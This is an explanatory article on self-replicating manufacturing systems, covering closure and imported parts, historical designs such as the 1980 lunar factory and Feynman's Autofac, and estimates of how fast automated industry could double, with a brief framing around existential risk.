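# Self-replicating manufacturing and existential risk: does rapid growth of productive capacity help or hurt safety?

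## What a self-replicating manufacturing system is

Some engineers and forecasters expect that machines able to make more machines like themselves could multiply industrial output many times within years. People disagree about whether such growth would make humanity safer. Some argue that the extra output would pay for protection against the worst catastrophes. Others argue that the growth would leave less time to respond to new dangers, make weapons cheap, and free rulers and AI systems from the dependence on human workers that now limits what they can do.

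In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons falls outside this definition, however many people it kills, because the survivors could eventually rebuild.

Safety work means the research, equipment and institutions meant to lower existential risk, such as vaccine plants, shelters, inspection regimes and research on keeping AI systems under control. Bostrom pointed out that lowering existential risk is a global public good. Everybody benefits, including those who paid nothing, so markets may supply too little of it. Greater wealth therefore does not automatically lead to more safety work, because someone has to decide to fund it. Productive capacity, the other quantity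 in the dispute, is the amount of physical goods that an economy or a system can make in a given time, and the same capacity can make respirators or missiles.

A self-replicating manufacturing system is a set of machines that together can make a working copy of the whole set as well as other products. The other products make the system useful to its owner. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, call such a system a "maker-replicator". They use a different name for replicators that evolve by natural selection, which a manufacturing system does not need to do.

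### One machine, one factory or a whole economy

The set can be as small as a single machine that carries every tool it needs to copy itself, but this design is very demanding. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the standard survey of the field, recounts a complaint by the geneticist Lionel Penrose that one early scheme called for a box of at least 32,000 parts.

A factory makes self-replication easier by dividing the labour. It is sufficient for its furnaces, lathes and robots to be able to make copies of all the furnaces, lathes and robots on the site together, even if no lathe can make another lathe alone.

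An economy comes closer to replicating itself than any single site does, because no single site has everything it needs to make a copy of itself. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer named Friedman, who took the factories of the United States as proof that a self-replicating system can exist, since the existing factories must have come from earlier ones. Critics replied that this system includes people, who also have to be born and raised. Freitas and Merkle answered that an economy which makes all of its own physical structure is self-replicating whether humans or computers control it. That seems fair as a definition, but the existing economy proves only that machines and people together can reproduce the machines, and the argument about safety depends largely on what happens if the system no longer includes people.

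Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, use "self-replicator" more narrowly, to mean a complete set of machines in one place that builds another complete set somewhere else. They avoid the term for the lunar industry they propose, in which one laboratory might make all the Moon's computer chips and ship them to specialised sites. Industry on Earth is networked in this way, and they suspect that this arrangement is more efficient. A network grows one facility at a time, such as a chip plant or a smelter, and never produces a complete copy of itself. The distinction matters less for safety than for engineering, because either arrangement can multiply its output.

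### Von Neumann's constructor

An old objection is that no machine can copy itself. To do so, the machine would need a description of itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a scheme for a self-replicating machine with four parts. A constructor builds whatever machine its instructions specify. A description, which he pictured as a tape, holds the instructions for building the other three parts. A copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller runs the building and copying in order.

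*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes how the physical version would work. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts. Following the instructions on its tape, it picks up a part and tests whether it is the right one. If not, it throws the part back and tries again. Once it has the right part, it finds the next one and joins the two. It continues until it has built a second machine, complete except that its tape is blank. The parent then copies its own tape onto the blank one, and the last instruction switches the offspring on. This avoids an infinite regress because the tape does not have to describe itself; the machine copies it as a photocopier copies a page. Living cells do something similar with DNA, whose structure was still unknown when von Neumann worked out the idea.

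Von Neumann showed rigorously that self-copying involves no contradiction, using an abstract pattern on a grid of squares, each of which can be in one of 29 states. His work doesn't establish how much self-copying would cost or how fast it would be, because his physical machine gets its parts free and ready-made. He recognized that the problem of self-copying disappears if the parts are complicated enough. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by pushing a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse. Any claim that a machine copies itself is therefore incomplete without an account of what the machine receives from outside.

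### Closure and imported parts

Engineers measure how fully a system can replicate itself by its closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that it can supply. Freitas and Zachary (1981) also include information, so a factory that depends on human operators for control lacks full closure even if it makes all its own parts. Components that a system must import are nicknamed "vitamins", after the vitamin C that the human body must get from food.

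A closure figure means little without its unit. Take an invented machining cell that weighs one tonne, costs $100,000 and contains 1,000 parts.

| Parts | Made by the system? | Mass (kg) | Cost ($) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, beds, housings | Yes | 800 | 8,000 | 60 |
| Gears, shafts, fasteners | Yes | 120 | 12,000 | 700 |
| Motors and cable | Yes | 60 | 10,000 | 40 |
| Precision bearings | No | 12 | 10,000 | 60 |
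| Sensors and lasers | No | 7 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Chips and control boards | No | 1 | 40,000 | 100 |

The system makes 980 of the 1,000 kilograms, so its closure is 98% by mass. It is 80% by number of parts and only 30% by value. Closure by mass would matter most on the Moon, because launch companies charge by the kilogram. On Earth, shipping 20 kilograms costs very little, but every copy needs another $70,000 of imports, so a thousand new cells need $70 million worth. If suppliers can increase their deliveries by only a tenth each year, then in the long run the number of cells also grows by about a tenth each year, however quickly the cells could otherwise copy themselves.

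Chips come first on almost every list of imports because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of machinery. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs around 35,000 times as much as its product, so importing chips is an easy way to save equipment at first. Metzger and colleagues agree that nearly full closure is far easier than full closure, but in their model of an exponentially growing lunar industry, even the tiny chips become too expensive to launch within a few decades. In their plan, the industry therefore imports whole machines first, then boxes of electronics, then only the chips, and finally makes the chips too.

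The last few per cent are hard for raw materials as well. Freitas and Zachary worked this out for lunar soil with what they called an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that a factory must process for each unit mass of machine. For a given element,

R = O / (E × I),

where O is the element's share of the finished machine, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction that the chemistry recovers (they assumed 0.93). An element that makes up 1% of the machine but only 0.001% of the soil gives a ratio of about 1,075, or more than a tonne of soil per kilogram of machine. If the factory extracts everything from one stream of soil, the scarcest element sets the ratio for the whole.

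Freitas and Zachary ran the calculation for three lists of elements. In every case the factory reached more than 90% closure with ratios between 2 and 14. Reaching 100% took a ratio of 45 for a lunar factory they had designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 for the 84 elements used across American industry. They therefore recommended both importing the last 5 or 10% and designing machines out of common elements.

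Every machine added to make a missing part contains parts that must also be made. Suppose each part on the list requires, on average, *m* further parts that are not yet on it. If *m* is one or more, the list never ends. If *m* is one half, a list of 1,000 parts grows by 500, then 250, then 125, and levels off at 2,000. Nobody has established the smallest set of machines that can make all of its own parts. The industrial economy shows that a finite set can do so, but that set is enormous.

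The systems described so far are of ordinary size and need mines, furnaces and floor space. Molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build things by placing individual molecules, would change the figures. Freitas and Merkle calculate that one proposed molecular arm, which exists only as a design, would have a ratio of about 50 to one, compared with 35,000 to one for the chip machine, and would produce its own mass in about four seconds. J. Storrs Hall, who writes on self-replicating systems, contrasts this route with the more familiar one of adding robots to existing industrial machinery until the whole system can reproduce itself. Bostrom worried that nanotechnology could lead to bacteria-sized robots that feed on organic matter and consume the biosphere. Such runaway copying is a separate danger from a boom in factories.

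### Starting from parts, from metal or from ore

Closure also depends on where the process begins. A system may assemble copies from finished parts that people deliver, make the parts itself from refined materials such as steel bar, copper wire and silicon, or mine ore and do every later step too. Each earlier starting point requires the machines of whole additional industries. People who say "self-replicating" without qualification may mean any of these systems.

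Much of the apparent disagreement comes from not specifying where the production process starts. Gershenson and Čejková write that factories in which robots build robots have never existed. Forty years earlier, Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc was about to open a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 supervisors and a first-year output worth about $70 million. Robots can clearly do much of the machining and assembly of robots, but no plant has ever covered the whole chain from ore to finished robot without people.

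According to Freitas and Merkle, Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit took in iron ore, coal and rubber and sent out finished cars, with nearly complete closure in parts. But that closure was for cars, which cannot build a car plant, so the complex did not replicate itself.

### The 1980 lunar factory

The most detailed early design for a self-replicating factory used raw soil as its input. According to Freitas and Merkle, a working group had calculated that an ordinary automated plant of 100 tonnes on the Moon would need 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells. A plant that first built more plants could do it much faster. In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought together a team at the University of Santa Clara that spent about ten weeks studying this idea and other uses of automation in space.

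The team proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed". Paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would strip-mine a ring around the site. One section of the factory would use acid to separate the soil into its elements, another would cast and laser-cut parts, and a third would assemble them, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would be 120 metres across and draw 1.7 megawatts. Freitas and Merkle stress that the team aimed at 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, and even included a 7-tonne chip plant. The team did not aim for full closure in information, and operators on Earth might run the factory by remote control.

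The study's two best-known numbers, a mass of 100 tonnes and one year to make a copy, were assumptions. The team chose the mass because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, because it fell between earlier estimates, and because a former head of NASA had already used the figure in public. It chose the copying time, which is also the design's doubling time, on similar grounds. Freitas and Zachary, who took part in the study, called the figures for individual components crude estimates and the whole design a proof of principle. To demonstrate closure in parts, the team would have needed an inventory of every screw, washer and spring in the seed, so it argued only that closure was plausible. The 7-tonne chip plant looks like the weakest estimate, because Metzger and colleagues single out chip-making equipment as too heavy to launch at the start.

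The study found no physical or logical barrier, and it broke a vague idea into subsystems that engineers could criticise one by one. It did not establish that a factory of any particular mass can copy itself in any particular time. Hardware was slow to follow. Freitas and Merkle report that a 1998 conference offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a self-replicating machine on the spot, in any physical medium, and that nobody entered.

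### Robots that assemble robots

By 2004 a few laboratories had built working replicators from LEGO-based modules. In the most developed recent work, *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (2022), Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed robots and building material as one kit. The basic block, or voxel, is a 65-gram open cube about 10 centimetres on a side. Magnets hold the blocks together, and contacts on each face carry power and data. Other modules contain a battery and controller, a motorised joint or a gripper.

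A robot made from the kit walks across a lattice of blocks like an inchworm. To build another robot, it anchors a control block and a gripper to the lattice and works outwards from there, because the magnets would hold down a robot that lay flat on the surface. Its gripper can grasp only three of the module types, so it first attaches the others to a part it can hold. A central computer plans every move.

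The group also modelled how copying would affect construction speed. A lone robot building a cube has to make a trip for every block, which means 262,144 trips for a cube with 64 blocks along each edge. The trips lengthen as the cube grows, so the total time rises roughly as the fourth power of the edge length. If the robot first builds as many helpers as there are blocks along an edge, the time rises only as the third power. With a mixture of small and large robots, it rises as the second power. The group calculated these gains with a model that counts steps and did not measure them on a working swarm.

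In terms of closure, the robots supply little beyond assembly. People make the blocks from laminated circuit boards, solder the connections and reinforce them with epoxy. The motors, batteries and controllers also come from outside. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the laboratory, told MIT News that even fully autonomous assembly, with robots able to plan and build both structures and larger robots, was still years away. In Science News Explores' *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, the roboticist Hod Lipson said that robots cannot replicate out of control if they need humans to make their parts.

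## Designs that would use existing technology

The MIT robots are built from blocks that only one laboratory makes. Two proposals on LessWrong, a forum with many posts about AI and forecasting, start from goods that anyone can buy. One is a cheap robot arm that assembles more arms from parts ordered online, and the other is a miniature machine shop that cuts nearly all of its own parts from steel. Both are informal posts with rough numbers, and some of the most useful engineering criticism of them is in the replies.

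### A robot arm assembled from parts ordered online

In July 2014 a mechanical engineer writing as Algernoq posted *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*, which proposed a robot arm that would assemble copies of itself. The arm would use hobby servos (small motors sold for model aircraft), a few webcams and a gripper that can hold screws, servos and flat laser-cut parts. Blocks with cut-outs would hold two pieces in place while the arm drove in a screw. The arm would check each delivery against a parts list, assemble the copy and run a performance test. A free public library would store the parts lists and assembly instructions, so that other people could add designs for other robots.

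Algernoq estimated that robot arms sell for about twice the cost of their components, both for $200 hobby arms and for industrial arms priced at $40,000 or more. The difference covers engineering, assembly and shipping. An arm that assembled its own copies could undercut the $200 product, spread among hobbyists, and push makers of other goods to automate in the same way.

However, self-assembly removes only part of that markup. The components still need shipping, probably in several parcels instead of one. Engineering is free only if volunteers do it, and volunteers could just as well design an arm for an ordinary factory. A manufacturer that buys 10,000 servos also pays less for each than a hobbyist who buys six.

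One reader asked why the owner would not order a finished arm instead. If assembling bought parts counts as self-replication, a robot that orders a copy of itself should count too. The robot that "reproduces" by pushing in a fuse raises the same problem. Algernoq answered that the purpose was to make something useful for less money, so the proposal depends on whether the arm would be cheaper.

Another reader thought it would not be, for the same reason that 3D printers have not displaced factory-made plastic goods. If a mould costs $20,000 and makes parts for 10 cents each, while a printer makes them for $2 each without a mould, the printer is cheaper only up to about 10,500 parts. Algernoq partly agreed, and listed the cases in which self-replication might still be the better option: sudden changes in demand, places such as Mars where shipping is very expensive, equipment that keeps getting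 destroyed, and large natural resources that no factory yet uses. Most of these are small markets today, but the last could be enormous, and the second proposal is meant to exploit it.

### The Autofac

*It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024) describes a machine that would make most of its parts and assemble them. Feynman, an engineer who had worked on supercomputers, robots and AI, called it the Autofac, after a Philip K. Dick story about a nationwide network of automated factories. The factories in the story also produce miniature replicas of themselves, as Freitas and Merkle recount.

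The Autofac is a metal shed one metre on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. Inside, a robot 30 centimetres tall, with two arms and a mobile base, works at a computer-controlled mill and lathe. The shed also contains a tool grinder, an oven for hardening steel, and equipment for drawing wire, rolling sheet metal, cutting screw threads, winding motors and grinding ball bearings. Some of the tools have no motor, such as the press, which the robot operates by pulling a lever.

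To start a copy, the owner feeds in a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. The Autofac builds a second shed against its own to keep the rain out, and spends about a month filling it with machines. The owner then has a second 50-kilogram Autofac and a can of scrap metal and used lubricant. Between copies, the owner could earn money by using the machine to make metal parts from customers' designs, as existing businesses do.

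Feynman puts the inputs at 92% steel by weight, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else. The last 2%, about one kilogram, is the "starter pack", which includes the electronics, copper wire, grinding wheels and insulation. He got these percentages by scaling down the whole American economy, not from a parts list for this machine. The lubricant and cutting fluid need another source, because they come to 3.6 kilograms per copy, too much for a one-kilogram pack. He suggests that the machines might eventually make lubricant from carbon in the air.

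A vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text, would control the robot, mostly from a distant data centre. Feynman conceded that the models of 2024 were poor at arithmetic, long-term planning and precise control, so he gave those jobs to ordinary software. A calculator does the arithmetic. A project-planning program tracks thousands of tasks, so the model only has to choose the next one and add a repair task when something fails. Standard manufacturing software turns the design of a part into movements of the cutting tool. The model still has to clamp the parts, detect problems and decide how to respond. It would learn from metalworking books, videos of machinists, and people who explain their choices while operating the robot remotely.

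### Five weeks per copy

Feynman's estimate of the copying time starts with a full-size machine shop. He took the price of all the machines in it, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the remainder as wages. This came to about one year of work for one machinist, and a professional machinist whom he asked gave a similar figure. He then made three adjustments:

T = 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks.

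The factor of 1/5 accounts for size. The tools are a fifth as long as ordinary ones, and a cutter moving at the usual speed crosses a part a fifth as long in a fifth of the time. The factor of 1/4 accounts for continuous work, since a week has 168 hours and a machinist works about 40 of them. The factor of 2 accounts for clumsiness, because Feynman expects the robot to take twice as long as a person on the same job.

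The size adjustment is the most doubtful. It applies to cutting, but clamping a part, measuring it or working out why a drill broke does not become five times faster because the part is small. If half of the machinist's year is spent on such work, the result is (0.5 × 1/5 + 0.5) × 1/4 × 2 = 0.3 years, or nearly 16 weeks. Small machines also need finer work. To keep the same relative accuracy, a bearing that could be off by five micrometres at full size can be off by only one.

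Feynman calls the machinist-year estimate too high, because the price of a machine tool also covers transport, marketing and profit. It could also be too low, because the price reflects production in factories with specialised equipment, which need fewer hours of labour than one machinist with general tools. He acknowledges that he may have overlooked some specialised equipment.

Small errors in the estimated copying time lead to huge errors in the projected number of machines. If each machine takes a tenth of a year to copy itself, the population doubles ten times a year. One machine becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after one year and 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, after three.

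| Time per copy | Machines after 1 year | Machines after 3 years | Years to reach a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 3 |
| 10 weeks | 32 | 32,768 | 6 |
| 16 weeks | 10 | 1,024 | 9 |
| 26 weeks | 4 | 64 | 15 |

Wear hardly changes these numbers. Feynman expects each Autofac to make at least seven copies before it wears out, and if each makes exactly seven, the total after 30 rounds is only about a tenth lower. Paid work lowers the total much more, because a machine cannot fill customers' orders while it copies itself. If each Autofac spends half its time on paid work, the number of machines doubles every ten weeks and reaches about 33,000 after three years, instead of a billion. The fast schedule therefore requires an investor who pays for every input until the growth stops.

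The shed is so small because a smaller shop can copy itself faster. The full-size shop on which Feynman modelled it weighs 6,250 kilograms and, with a robot in place of the machinist, would need about 25 weeks to copy itself. In two years, one such shop would become 16, with a total mass of 100 tonnes, while one Autofac would become a million, with a total mass of 50,000 tonnes. Feynman would therefore do most of the copying at the smallest size and build larger machines only at the end.

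### The plan for Baffin Island

Feynman would put the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. The island is larger than California, has about 15,000 inhabitants and an iron mine, and is almost always windy. In the first year, people would supply electricity, steel and starter packs. By then there would be a thousand machines, which would start to build wind turbines and a steel mill. The mill would heat iron-rich rock, blow hydrogen through it to remove the oxygen, and melt the metal with a little carbon. After that, people would deliver only starter packs, and two years later there would be a billion Autofacs on 400,000 square kilometres of the island.

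Each machine draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so a billion would draw 3 terawatts. This is about 26,000 terawatt-hours a year, compared with world electricity production of roughly 31,000 in the mid-2020s. Spread over the available land, the demand is

3 × 10¹² W ÷ 4 × 10¹¹ m² = 7.5 W/m².

Large wind farms on land produce roughly 0.5 to 2 watts per square metre, averaged over the year and over all the ground between the turbines. At that density, the island could power 67 million to 270 million Autofacs. Better turbines would not close the gap, because turbines must be spaced apart to avoid taking wind from one another. With seven rotor diameters between neighbours, the rotors' total area is only 1.6% of the land area, so each square metre of rotor would have to average about 470 watts. Most land turbines produce 200 to 400 watts per square metre of rotor at full power, which they reach only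 part of the time.

Feynman hoped to gain from building very tall wind turbines because he assumed that a turbine's output rises as the fifth power of its height. A reader corrected him. The area swept by the blades rises as the square of the height, wind speed rises as roughly the seventh root of the height, and output depends on the cube of the wind speed. The combined exponent is about 2.4, so doubling the height multiplies output by about 5 instead of 32.

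The shortage of wind affects the final number of machines more than the speed of growth. At 1 watt per square metre, the island could support about 130 million machines, and the population would reach that number after 27 doublings instead of 30. Growth would stop at about an eighth of the intended size, but only about four months early.

The supply of starter packs looks like a tighter limit. In the last doubling, half a billion new machines would each need a pack within five weeks, or about 14 million packs a day. Phone makers worldwide ship a little over 3 million smartphones a day, and each pack would need cameras, processors and motor controllers. Electronics firms would have to increase their output several times over within months, and existing chip plants cannot expand that fast.

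The machines also have to spread out. Freitas and Merkle note that replicators fixed to a surface grow exponentially for only a few generations. After that, neighbours block the ones in the middle, and only those at the edge can keep copying. The Autofac avoids this because new machines can be moved away, but in the last five weeks that would mean hauling 25 million tonnes of them across roadless tundra. Feynman's copying time does not include building the vehicles, roads or power lines.

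He estimates that the billion machines would amount to about a third of the world's industrial capacity. That is plausible for steelworking, but their share of all industry would be much smaller, because machine shops cannot make medicines, plastics or chips. At ten copies a year, the machines would consume about 550 million tonnes of steel, against world production of about 1.9 billion. They would also need some 67,000 small steel mills, since Feynman calculates that one could supply 15,000 Autofacs.

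### Chips, alloys and precision

Several readers objected that the Autofac cannot make its own chips, circuit boards, lenses or image sensors. One suggested using older, cruder chips, but even 1980s chips need a couple of dozen unusual and extremely pure chemicals, so the machines would first have to build a chemical industry. Feynman does not claim that they could make these parts. He expects mass production to make the starter pack cheap, though he agreed with a critic that it is worth far more per kilogram than the steel. The Autofac's closure would therefore be much lower by value than by weight.

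Tool bits are another difficulty because they wear out quickly and are a major expense for machine shops. Feynman replied that the Autofac could cut bits from steel and harden them in its oven, then soften, recut and reharden them when they became blunt. Machinists worked this way before they switched to carbide bits. A reader pointed out that the "high-speed steel" used for such bits contains uncommon metals, which somebody would have to mine and refine or add to the starter pack.

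Feynman thinks a few alloys would be enough, just as four sizes of screw could replace the enormous range on sale. But his own short list shows how easy it is to miss a requirement. He named a neodymium alloy for motor cores, and a reader replied that this is a material for permanent magnets. Motor cores are normally made of thin plates of a special electrical steel with insulation between them. Another reader listed further needs, including heat-resistant furnace linings, rust-proof coatings, and dies for drawing wire, which are hard to cut with an ordinary mill or lathe. Each of these requires additional processes and equipment.

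The metallurgist Marinko (2026) raises the same difficulty about self-replicating space probes in *What the Comments Taught Me*. Marinko argues that the laws of physics limit these probes less than the ageing of materials and the need to close the whole chain of processes that makes each material. Ageing matters less for an Autofac, which has to last for months rather than for an interstellar voyage. Closing the chain is the same problem on Earth, except that an Autofac's owner can buy whatever is missing.

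Loss of precision is a less serious objection. A reader asked whether an Autofac could make a drill bit as accurate as its own. If errors grew by 10% with each copy, a machine would be 17 times less accurate than the original after 30 generations. Feynman answered that engineers worked out how to make precise tools with less precise ones between 1750 and 1840. For example, a machinist with no flat surface to copy can rub three metal plates together in pairs and scrape away the high spots until every pair fits, which happens only when all three plates are flat. The Autofac would need to use such methods in every generation to keep its accuracy constant, which would take time but require no new discovery.

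### Help from people

When the AI cannot solve a problem, it asks a person. The answer then goes to every other Autofac, so ideally nobody has to solve the same problem twice. This works only if new problems become rare faster than the machines multiply. If each of a billion Autofacs needed one hour of help a year, they would occupy 500,000 full-time workers. A staff of 1,000 could give each machine about seven seconds a year. Feynman told a reader that he could not prove that problems would become rare enough, and called this "a hope and only a hope".

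Another reader had worked for a company that spent more than ten years trying to automate its machining. Its robotic cells combined machine tools, parts cleaners and measuring machines. They often ran for six hours or more without help, but some needed frequent attention, and machining cells still needed people to do things like change worn cutting inserts and clear tangles of metal shavings. A five-week copying run is much longer, at about 870 hours, though this is only one company's experience and its robots did not have today's AI models.

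AI has advanced since Feynman wrote. He assumed models that could fold laundry and handle simple tools for short periods. By late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence was showing robots that folded laundry in unfamiliar homes, assembled packing boxes and made espresso for hours at a time. AI models have also become much better at carrying out long plans on a computer, which weakens a 2024 complaint that they could not work through a task list or tell when a task was done. Neither advance shows that a robot can spend a month running a machine shop, where a badly clamped part can break the tool and ruin days of work.

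### Why specialised factories are cheaper

The objection that large-scale production would undercut Algernoq's arm applies to the Autofac too. One critic argued that Feynman's design amounts to the existing industrial economy with worse parts. Manufacturers use plastic cases because they cost less than steel ones, and carbide bits because they save money overall. They pay people to oil and repair machines because that is cheaper than designing machines that never need it. Reversing these choices should make the products more expensive.

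A reader of Algernoq's post had taken the argument further. The owner of a self-replicating robot could improve it by dividing its work among specialised robots for mining, refining and power. They would then enlarge the furnaces, move the mines closer to good ore and hire people wherever they were cheaper than robots. The result would be the present economy, which grows by a few per cent a year, so a single robot that did everything should grow even more slowly.

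Feynman replied that he simplified the design to shorten the copying time. The machine's output only has to be worth more than its inputs, even if other producers can make the same things more cheaply. He said much of Soviet industry failed to meet that condition. If a wasteful machine meets it and doubles in five weeks, it soon outproduces an efficient one that doubles in 25.

This reply answers the argument about growth better than the argument about cost. The present economy grows slowly partly because people consume most of its output and because factories cannot manufacture more workers, so its growth rate does not limit how fast machines that need no workers could multiply. But nobody has shown that the Autofac would meet Feynman's minimum. Electricity would cost only about $260 per copy at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the prices of the starter pack, the computing and the human help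 are unknown, and the market for small custom parts is limited, as Feynman acknowledges. One experienced reader thought that an Autofac with imported electronics and human remote operators had been technically possible for decades but could not compete with ordinary factories. If that is right, cheaper control by AI is the main thing that could make it competitive.

### Auxons in the desert

In 1995, the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt published a more ambitious design for a system that would use sunlight, air and ordinary desert soil. Bass's *Robot, Build Thyself* describes small robots called auxons that run along a grid of ceramic tracks among solar panels. Some scrape up the top inch of soil and carry it to electric ovens, and others turn the extracted metals and silicon into more panels and robots.

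Their main contribution was a chemical cycle that uses only common elements. Hot silicon removes the oxygen from the oxides of iron, magnesium and other metals, and turns into quartz. Carbon then removes the oxygen from the quartz, leaving silicon and carbon monoxide. Hydrogen converts the carbon monoxide into carbon and water, and electricity splits the water to recover the hydrogen. After the first supply of silicon and carbon, the cycle regenerates the chemicals it needs. Industry has tried similar methods, but the heat costs too much unless power is very cheap.

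Freitas and Merkle note that parts of the cycle run at up to 2,300°C, and that hydrogen at such temperatures can leak and explode. Lackner and Wendt never listed the elements in the robots, furnaces and chip-making plant, so they showed closure for the chemicals that process the soil but not for the machines.

The auxons would take three to six months to double. Bass writes that a colony the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover North America in ten years. But ten years allows only 20 doublings at that pace, enough to cover about 5,500 square kilometres. Covering the continent takes about 32 doublings, or 16 years. To cover it in ten years, the colony would have to double every four months or slightly faster.

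Freitas and Merkle also offer a rough check on the Autofac. They found that the copying times in several earlier designs, including the auxons and the lunar factory, rise roughly as the fourth root of mass. Under this rule, scaling the lunar factory down to 50 kilograms gives a copying time of about 8 weeks, and scaling up from a 20-kilogram auxon gives about 25 weeks. Feynman's estimate of five weeks is shorter than either. Because the rule is based on other designers' guesses, the comparison shows only that he is more optimistic than they were.

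Lackner and Wendt calculated that a million square kilometres of their auxon system could produce 25 times the world's electricity output at the time, or nearly 40 watts per square metre. That is at least 20 times what a large wind farm produces, although it assumes that panels cover almost all of the ground. Feynman's choice of wind is understandable, because a machine shop can make much of a turbine from steel, while solar cells need a silicon industry.

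### What people have built

The best-known working machine of this kind is RepRap, a low-cost 3D printer that prints parts for more printers. In 2008, *Machine replicates itself*, a post on Michael Nielsen's blog, reported the project's announcement that a RepRap had replicated itself. The printer had made only the parts unique to its design. People bought the motors, electronics and other standard parts and assembled the copy by hand, which according to Algernoq took more than nine hours of careful work. Algernoq's arm would do all of the assembly itself but would not make any of the parts.

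An earlier project came closer to the Autofac's metalworking. The builder's account, *First attempt at self-reproducing machine tool (SRMT)*, describes two milling machines from 1995 to 1997. He designed them so that a person could use them to make all of their parts except those sold as standard stock. Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005), in *Self-reproducing machines*, automated the assembly instead, using robots made of identical motorised cubes, but people had to supply the cubes.

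No project appears to have both made most of its parts and assembled them without a person at the controls. Feynman expected the Autofac to take many years of effort and said that, given his age and health, he would leave founding the company to someone else. He also thought a different approach might succeed first, in which humanoid robots that can work in existing factories replace the people who build the robots.

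## How fast automated capacity could double

If humanoid robots could replace the people in existing factories, the present economy, with its mines, power stations and factories, would become the self-replicating system, and nobody would need to design a new machine like the Autofac. The economy's doubling time would depend on how quickly it could build a second set of everything, including the robots. Several estimates put this at about a year for an economy that already runs without human labour. Reaching that stage from today's economy would take longer, because the first robots would have to come from factories that people run.

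### The growth formula

Let K be the value of all the machines and buildings, Y the value they add in a year after paying for materials, s the share of Y that their owners reinvest, and d the share of K that wears out each year. The stock grows at the rate

r = s(Y/K) − d,

and if new machines start work at once, the stock doubles in

T = ln 2 / r, or about 0.693 / r.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses government statistics for American manufacturing. In 2022 manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, a ratio of output to capital (Y/K) of 0.48. Dividing the capital by a year's output gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, which assumes that new machines stay idle until the whole second set is complete. If they start producing immediately, the doubling time falls to 1.4 years. Allowing for wear of 8% a year raises it to 1.7 years.

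All of these figures assume that manufacturers reinvest everything they produce. With the same 8% for wear, smaller shares give much slower growth:

| Share of output reinvested | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 16% | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 6% | 11 years |
| 20% | 2% | 43 years |

The bottom row resembles the present economy. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, argues that owners have little reason to build many more factories today because they could not staff them.

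The formula also assumes that Y/K stays constant as the stock grows. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours explains when this is reasonable in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools can make about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. But in a common textbook model where capital has a 40% share of output, doubling only the tools multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so Y/K falls by about a third. Robots would remove this limit because the economy could manufacture workers as well as tools.

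### Two estimates of about a year

Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of AI. They use "industrial explosion" to mean growth that speeds up as automated factories build more and better automated factories. They call their work a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the process to begin before robots can do everything. AI systems would first watch human workers through cameras and microphones, advise them as they work, and reorganise whole factories. Fully automated factories would come next, followed by machines that build on a molecular scale. In the first stage, they estimate that individual workers could become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Moving office workers into manual jobs might double the manual workforce. Together, these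 gains multiply to about tenfold.

A tenfold gain looks too high for the machines that exist now, so much of it would need new ones. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of technical posts, Binder calculated that running every American plant 168 hours a week would raise the maximum growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38 a year. This implies that running existing equipment longer could little more than double its output. Better management could raise output further, but probably not threefold. Later in the series, Binder cites government data showing that a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant, and he thinks AI could close only a third of that gap.

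For the fully automated stage, Davidson and Hadshar start from the two-year ratio for manufacturing. This ratio is too optimistic because new factories can take more than a year to build and robots cost money. But automated plants could run day and night, and skilled AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They conclude that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less.

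They also calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and is twice as productive per hour, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

However, the $100,000 covers only a small part of the cost of the robot factory, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over many years of production. If the number of factories has to double within one year, that year's robots must cover the full cost. If the owner would normally pay off the factory over ten years, this part of the robot's price rises tenfold. Rushed construction also adds costs. These corrections bring the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in the factories brings it back to about one.

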